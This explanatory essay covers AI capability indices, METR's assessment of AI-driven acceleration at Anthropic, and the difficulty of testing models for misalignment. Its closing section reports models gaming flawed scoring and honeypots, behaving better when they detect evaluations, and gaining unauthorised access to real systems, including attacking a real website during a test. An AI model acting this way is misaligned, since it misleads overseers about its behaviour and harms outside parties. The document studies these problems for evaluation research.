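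The results also don't depend heavily on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. Their main estimate was that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the repeated estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

The index can compare models across a much wider range of ability than any single test. GPT-2 and its far weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two recent models might both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. A chain of overlapping benchmarks can tell apart the models in each pair. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* therefore describes the index as "saturation-proof".

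That is true only as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. The newest ones are also the least well measured. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores sit on the flat, bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

The index is too imprecise to rank models with close scores. In Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4), and GPT-5.2 had 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). Anyone who wants to know which of two leading models is better at a job would learn more from a paired comparison on tasks from that job.

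### Faster progress since 2024

A long-range measure is most useful for following progress over several years. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two, and dated the acceleration to April 2024. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

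The method behind an earlier version of this finding often gave false alarms. Ho and colleagues had found an acceleration from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, also in April 2024. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

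Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did so with a better method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best on these three. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

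The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at writing a working program and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

Three of the four results agree, but they are not separate pieces of evidence. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME exam, all of which are also in the ECI. By the formula for correlated studies, the three results count as fewer than three separate ones.

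Another possible explanation is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. More than half of the benchmarks in the paper came out in April 2024 or later, and many involve coding, mathematics or long tasks on a computer. If new benchmarks favour the skills that companies had just started to train, the index will rise faster even if other abilities are improving at their old pace. Researchers could check this by recalculating the index with only older benchmarks, but recent models already score near the maximum on many of those.

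Epoch partly acknowledges this in its conclusion. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. There is good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but it is much less certain whether AI progress sped up in general.

### The general factor

One number can summarise dozens of benchmarks only because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two combinations explained most of the variation. One is close to the index. The other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics,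 as many Claude models are.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two explanations for the general factor. Companies may work on every field before each release, for example by buying training data for each, so all the scores rise together for unrelated reasons. Or an underlying ability may help with everything, as many psychologists believe one does in people.

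The difference matters for predicting abilities that nobody has tested. If an underlying ability drives the scores, a model with a high index should also be good at tasks its developer never considered. If the scores rise because companies work on each field separately, the index is a poor guide to any field they have neglected. Epoch AI leaves the question open. The index predicted METR's results well, but that doesn't settle it, because those results are about software, which every company works on.

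Either way, a general score can hide a specific ability. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, is one of the 38 benchmarks in the paper. Suppose that all 38 had equal weight and a slope of 1, and that a new model's Cybench score rose from 27% to 73% while its other scores stayed the same. This two-unit gain on Cybench would add about 0.05 to the average, the same as five weeks of ordinary progress at 0.55 units a year. A government worried about cyber attacks should look at the Cybench score itself.

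Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which reduce this problem in those two fields.

### Errors that benchmarks share

Combining benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them. The index includes SWE-bench Verified and its faults. Many other benchmarks also use automatic marking and tidy, self-contained tasks, so they may exaggerate how useful a model would be in messier work.

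The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, although the questions and answers would be the same. They would prefer to analyse individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the total score is available.

Training for the tests is a more obvious error that benchmarks could share. To look for it, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with ten that they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference could be due to chance.

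This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. It also can't detect training that improves scores on both sets, such as practice on benchmark-style questions.

Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As with the best of ten prompts, luck would inflate the highest of the 27 scores. If the versions were equally good and their scores independent, it would do so by about two standard errors on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be genuine.

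Epoch AI leaves Chatbot Arena-style ratings out of the ECI because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. It does use some scores that developers report, which may be cherry-picked. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which should limit the effect if the leaderboards publish bad scores as well as good ones. In the original paper, when a model had several results from different set-ups, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do, but it slightly favours models tested more often.

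### What a point on the index means

According to Epoch AI, only the differences between scores on the index are meaningful. In theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics doubt this, because the size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve that the method assumes.

The objection is easy to state mathematically. Let $g$ be any function that always increases, and replace every capability $C$ with $C' = g(C)$. If the curve for each benchmark changes to match,

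$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(g^{-1}(C') - D_b)}},$$

then every predicted score is the same as before. The data fit both scales equally well. They agree on the order of the models, but not on the distances between them.

No single scale is the true one, and the choice of scale can change which of two improvements looks larger. In one version of their analysis, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, which made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 much the larger. This surprised them, because many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made progress feel gradual, or that data on the oldest models were too sparse. But transforming the scores with $g(C) = 1 - e^{-C}$ makes the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about a third larger than the next one.

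The same problem explains why charts of AI progress can look so different. Ho and colleagues convert capability into a time horizon in minutes with

$$h = e^{3.69C - 4.58}.$$

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year makes a straight line on a chart of the index. The same gain multiplies the time horizon, measured in minutes, by 7.6 every year. Readers may therefore conclude that progress is steady if they see only the index chart, or explosive if they see only a chart of the time horizon in minutes.

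Epoch AI accepts that the scale is arbitrary and that other things people care about may not increase in proportion to it. It suggests interpreting differences by comparison with familiar models or with time horizons. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% instead of the S-shaped curve, and it fitted about equally well. The two curves are similar in the middle, so switching between them would probably not change the overall pattern. But the similar fit also confirms that the data can't show which curve is right.

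The objection only partly undermines the finding of faster progress. By the chain rule, the speed of progress on the new scale is $g'(C)$ times the speed on the old one. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, $g'(C)$ is the same just before and just after, so progress also doubles in speed on any other smooth scale. But a suitable $g$ can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. And if newer benchmarks work differently from older ones, the scale itself may bend where the newer ones replace the older ones.

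Some people would rather use a different kind of measure, such as pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI associates the acceleration of 2024 partly with this stage.

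*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, and using data on how much people use AI or would pay for it. The usage and payment data arrive later and are harder to collect, but are generally more meaningful. For most decisions, these measures seem better than a single number. An official can act on knowing whether a model can complete a particular network attack, but not on knowing whether its score has reached 160. The index is still useful for following the overall trend, which can't be judged from any single milestone.

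### Abilities that no benchmark tests

An index can only cover abilities that somebody has tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% how reliably it performs. None covered the abilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system, including evading human oversight, copying itself and developing AI on its own.

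Caban says the entire public benchmark corpus has this gap, which is probably too strong. METR, for example, tests skills relevant to AI research. But there are few such tests, and many models never take them, so they would have little influence on an average of 40 benchmarks even if it included them.

A model could therefore have a very high index score while nobody knew whether it could copy itself to another computer. If there is an underlying general ability, a high score would be some reason to suspect that it could. To find out how strong a reason, somebody would have to build a test of self-copying, run it on perhaps a dozen models with different index scores, and see whether the models with higher scores do better.

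## Reaching a judgement from different kinds of evidence

Researchers could build a test of self-copying, but they can't build a decisive test of whether AI is speeding up the development of AI, because a company would have to go through the same year twice, once with AI's help and once without. A smaller experiment wouldn't settle the question, since many developers now refuse to work without AI even for a study, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't answer the question either, and that direct evidence from inside AI companies is needed. That evidence consists of internal scores, records, interviews and surveys, each of which can mislead in a different way.

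The usual way to handle such a mixture is triangulation, which means comparing studies whose likely biases differ. If the studies agree, no single bias is likely to explain their agreement.

A small model shows how much variety is worth. Suppose that all studies of one kind share a bias, which is as likely to be upward as downward and has variance $\tau^2$. The biases of different kinds are independent, and each study also has its own noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ studies are divided equally among $k$ kinds, the expected squared error of their average is

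$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If both variances are 1, the expected squared error is 1.11 for nine studies of one kind and 0.44 for nine studies split evenly across three kinds. Three studies, one of each kind, have an expected squared error of 0.67, which is lower than a million studies of a single kind could achieve.

The model assumes that different kinds of study don't all lean the same way. If three quite different methods all tend to exaggerate, and all give an answer of about 2, the truth is probably below 2. If a method that tends to exaggerate gives 3 and one that tends to underestimate gives 1.5, the truth is probably somewhere between them. So it helps to work out the likely direction of each error, and the whole procedure has four steps:

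1. State the claim precisely enough that a source could count against it.
2. List the sources, and write beside each one the direction in which it is most likely to be wrong.
3. Look for a single error that could explain all the agreement. Sources that share such an error count as little more than one.
4. Say which source carries the conclusion, by leaving out each in turn and checking whether the conclusion changes.

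It is best to do the second step before seeing the results, because people easily find reasons to distrust a source they dislike.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

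METR had unusually broad access. According to its summary, reproduced in a commentary by the blogger thezvi (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), the access covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

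Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

| Evidence | Result | Likely direction of error | How METR used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Could be either | Main public measurement |
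| Training compute records | No faster growth | Probably small | To rule out a rival cause |
| Interviews with staff | Consistent with a doubling | Probably too high | Supporting evidence |
| Informal staff polls | 12 times as productive | Much too high | Very weak evidence |
| Evidence Anthropic removed | Not public | Unknown | Most of the best evidence |

The directions of error in the table are a judgement, and METR lists reasons why its overall figure could be too high or too low. But wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the figure, because METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably to compensate.

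### How much faster

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

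That interval understates the full uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate varies this much because the index's scale is arbitrary, and it fixes the order of the models better than the distances between them.

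METR also tried including models from all developers, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, making its later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. These explanations have different implications for the figure of 1.9, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

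The unreleased models add information that no outsider could have known. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. The newer models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. With only the public models, as thezvi notes, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was one big jump and that the pace had not changed lastingly.

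A longer period of data would make it easier to tell these two explanations apart. Suppose a single jump made one year's progress 1.9 times the usual amount, and then the old pace returned. The average over two years would be only 1.45 times the usual rate, whereas a lasting change in pace would keep it at 1.9.

METR notes that its estimate could also be too high for other reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. On the public evidence, Anthropic has quite likely sped up, but it is much less certain that it has doubled its pace.

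### How much of it is due to AI

A faster pace could have causes other than AI doing research, most obviously bigger training runs. METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. This is the firmest causal finding in the assessment, and it comes from direct records rather than people's impressions.

Ruling out compute leaves other possible causes. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also raise the pace, and may have contributed to the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found.

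METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure. The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. AI was mostly helping researchers rather than making important contributions by itself.

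The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI added 0.24, and if it rose to 3, AI added 1.6. AI's possible contribution therefore varies nearly sevenfold, and doubt about the 80% widens that range.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it is not confident in this result. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it may change again.

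### What staff surveys can show

In October 2026, Anthropic staff answered informal Slack polls by adding emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. Infobae reports that this was because people had put little effort into answering and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

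The second reason would apply even if every answer were accurate. Suppose a share $s$ of the time that progress used to take went on work that AI now does $u$ times as fast, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The overall pace rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}.$$

With $u = 12$, the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one if $s$ is about 25%, and 3 times the old one if $s$ is about 73%. The same poll result therefore fits every figure in METR's range. Whether the staff are right about the 12 also makes little difference to the pace. If $s$ is 55%, a twelvefold gain doubles the pace and a sixfold gain multiplies it by 1.8.

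People doubted such surveys well before October. On LessWrong, wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk's reaction to an earlier Anthropic survey, in which heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x and an average above 3x. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. In METR's first developer trial, after all, people had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. When a later survey gave a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question people had been given and how long they had spent answering it. It also said that Anthropic should say so if it did not consider the survey very meaningful.

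The rise from 2 to 12 might still be informative if staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, since the exaggeration would cancel out. But the surveys covered different groups and did not all use the same method. To make the comparison worthwhile, Anthropic would have to ask a random sample of staff the same question at regular intervals.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own upward bias. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to the figure and found that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, they all imply that a researcher's effective output rose by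 more than a factor of two (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about quality matters most, because an AI system can easily write 50 lines where a person would have written 20.

The polls and the code counts both point to a large gain, but their agreement adds little to the benchmark result because both probably exaggerate the gain and neither measures the pace of the whole company.

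METR had already taken this view of surveys when the answers pointed the other way. In May 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results gave little information about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse answer options, the way Anthropic framed the survey, and METR's own experience that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

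METR said that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That absence is some evidence because many outsiders had been using the model since February. It would be almost no evidence if only Anthropic's staff could use the model, which is one reason the November assessment needed inside access.

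The May review also criticised the report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before it could do all the research itself. Throughout that period, the results of a survey could be reassuring if it covered only whether a model can replace a researcher.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a cut affected its conclusions.

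Readers therefore can't carry out the fourth step of the procedure. They can see that leaving out the polls changes nothing, but they can't tell what would change without the evidence that mattered most. METR says that much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outsider with the same documents might well have reached a different figure.

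The public is in effect relying on a single source, METR's judgement, so METR's reliability matters in the same way as the chance that a test is broken. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also says that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Publishing these facts counts in METR's favour, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid such criticism.

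A more basic weakness is that almost every source in the assessment came from Anthropic. Benchmarks, compute records and interviews are different kinds of evidence, so they are unlikely to share a flaw in method. But they could all be biased in the same way if Anthropic chose what to provide, and it did withhold a small number of items as too sensitive. It is unclear which direction that bias would take. A company might want its research to look fast if it is preparing to sell shares, or slow if it has promised to take precautions when its research speeds up.

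Anthropic did once make the pace look slower. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Evidence of this quality cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so "about 2" would have been more informative. A reader told only that the figure was below 2 might have imagined 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

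METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers that August report and came out on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster.

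That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them in confidence to a second group of reviewers. Those reviewers could check whether METR had weighed the details sensibly, though they would not catch errors in Anthropic's records if they worked from the same records. thezvi would go further and have the US Congress demand the full report.

McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety commitments). The report would be most useful if it released some of the missing evidence, since repeating the index result would add no new evidence.

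### Two claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Mixed evidence can support one claim well and a closely related one badly. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, for example by making a program run the attacker's code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and examined the two skills separately.

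For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

Some people had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good, and Epoch AI could explain why. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the first comparisons also used nearly saturated benchmarks, which hid the difference that newer, harder benchmarks later showed.

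Other evidence agreed, though some of it was not independent. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, but Epoch AI had already put some of the institute's scores into its index. One result the index could not include came from a range called Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts and no other model completed. Anthropic's own work on real software found that Mythos Preview often produced attacks that ran arbitrary code, which earlier models could rarely do. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but that can't explain the scores other organisations measured. If the model were not unusually good at exploiting flaws, it would take several unrelated errors to produce all of this evidence.

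The evidence about finding flaws looked just as impressive at first. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed, and the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Among companies with early access, Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks.

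But higher spending alone could explain nearly all of this evidence. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so far more computing power went into the search than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The count of flaws and the companies' reports both come from this better-funded search, so their agreement doesn't help rule out that explanation.

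Two other results suggest that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The start-up AISLE says even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The second result comes from curl, a heavily checked piece of software that people had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

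Epoch AI takes the curl result to mean that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. The result could equally mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little. A test on code that nobody had searched recently would have been more informative.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Its strengths in searching for flaws were probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Both save a lot of time for the people who check the reports, so they could matter a great deal even if the model found no more flaws than its predecessors.

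Unlike the question about Anthropic's pace, this one has a feasible test. A tester could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to look for flaws in the same previously unsearched programs. People who didn't know which model had written each report would then count the real flaws. If the older model found nearly as many, spending would explain most of the surge.

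## Why tests for misalignment are hard to make decisive

Misalignment is harder to test than ability. A tester can find out which of two models is better at finding flaws in code by giving both the same code. A model is misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users, for example by inventing a result or switching off a safeguard that gets in its way. The concern is how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, which a test can't sample directly.

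### Ability and tendency

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. For a dangerous ability, the important quantity was the best success rate that any set-up could produce. For a tendency, it is an average over the situations in which people really use the model:

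$$u = \sum_s P(s)\,b(s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the share of real use that consists of situation $s$, and $b(s)$ is the chance that the model does something bad in that situation. A tester knows neither exactly. Patterns of use keep changing, and the situations that matter most, such as a model working on the software that monitors it, may be a tiny share of real use.

The value of $b(s)$ may also change because a tester set up the situation. A police force that measured speeding only beside visible cameras would have the same problem, and adding more visible cameras would not solve it.

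### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. Signs of it may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that recognises every test but always behaves the same way causes no trouble for testers.

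If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and it detects every test, it will have the same perfect record as a model that always behaves well. In that case the likelihood ratio of a perfect record is 1, so the record is no evidence about which kind of model the tester has. This breaks the third condition for a decisive test, that the claim and its rivals lead to sharply different results.

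Partial awareness makes the result too low rather than worthless. Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at its real rate $u$ in the rest. The tests will measure

$$(1-w)\,u.$$

If a model's real rate of misbehaviour is 1%, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate will be about 0.1%. Ten different tests that the model recognises equally often will all give about 0.1%, and their agreement will look reassuring. A new test would help only if the model recognised it less often than the others.

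Some evidence suggests that alignment tests share features that give them away. In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had investigator agents explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models can increasingly distinguish the two. Often the clue was that the environment looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, an opportunity to misbehave that testers plant as bait.

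Both groups in this comparison are tests, so the study doesn't directly measure whether models can tell a test from real use. The result is still worrying, because a model that can pick out alignment tests could behave unusually well in them. The two cues also come from the way people build such tests. Artificial environments are cheap and safe, and honeypots let testers avoid waiting for a rare temptation to arise naturally. Testers can make an environment more realistic, but the honeypot seems harder to remove because the test depends on it.

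A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

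A strength of this design is that only the line changed. But it used one environment, peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model might read the line as a hint to behave. Fable 5.2 may also have been suspicious without the line, in which case 34% is itself too low. In a separate check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task that was not a honeypot but had flaws in its scoring, and the model exploited those flaws. Its near-zero cheating rate on most of peralice's honeypots was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

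Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), it can bias estimates of misalignment in either direction, and some models respected warnings more in production than in evaluations. One explanation is that a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to a real target. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. Irregular told a model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

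A tester who knows that a model is aware it is being tested still doesn't know which way to correct the score. In *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper that placed honeypots in four production codebases, awareness typically suppressed bad behaviour, but some models misbehaved even when they recognised the honeypot.

Models' awareness of being tested also seems to be growing. During Anthropic's audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the changes made the model look safer or more dangerous. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's similar finding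 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model takes no bad action in 3,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad actions is 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would include about 1,000 bad actions. The tester would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one bad action per million uses.

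Whether 1,000 bad actions are tolerable depends on what they are. Users may put up with a model that occasionally exaggerates how thoroughly it has checked its work, but even one act of sabotage against a safety system may be unacceptable.

Real models misbehave at rates that a small test would miss. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it attempt real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in 0.25% of the tasks, or about 1 in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A tester who tried only 100 of these tasks would have a 78% chance of seeing no such behavior, and would need to try about 1,200 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

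The 0.1% bound also assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the test has only about 30 independent observations. The tester could then say only that the model probably misbehaves in fewer than about 10% of scenarios like these.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any bad action. If graders catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Anthropic's first search for accidents like the one at Irregular missed one, which made the record look cleaner than it was. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised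 access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and those contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A useful incident rate would count only the runs in which the model had an opportunity to do the same thing. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 120 million, which is very misleading because most of them showed no sign of internet access and so no obvious opportunity.

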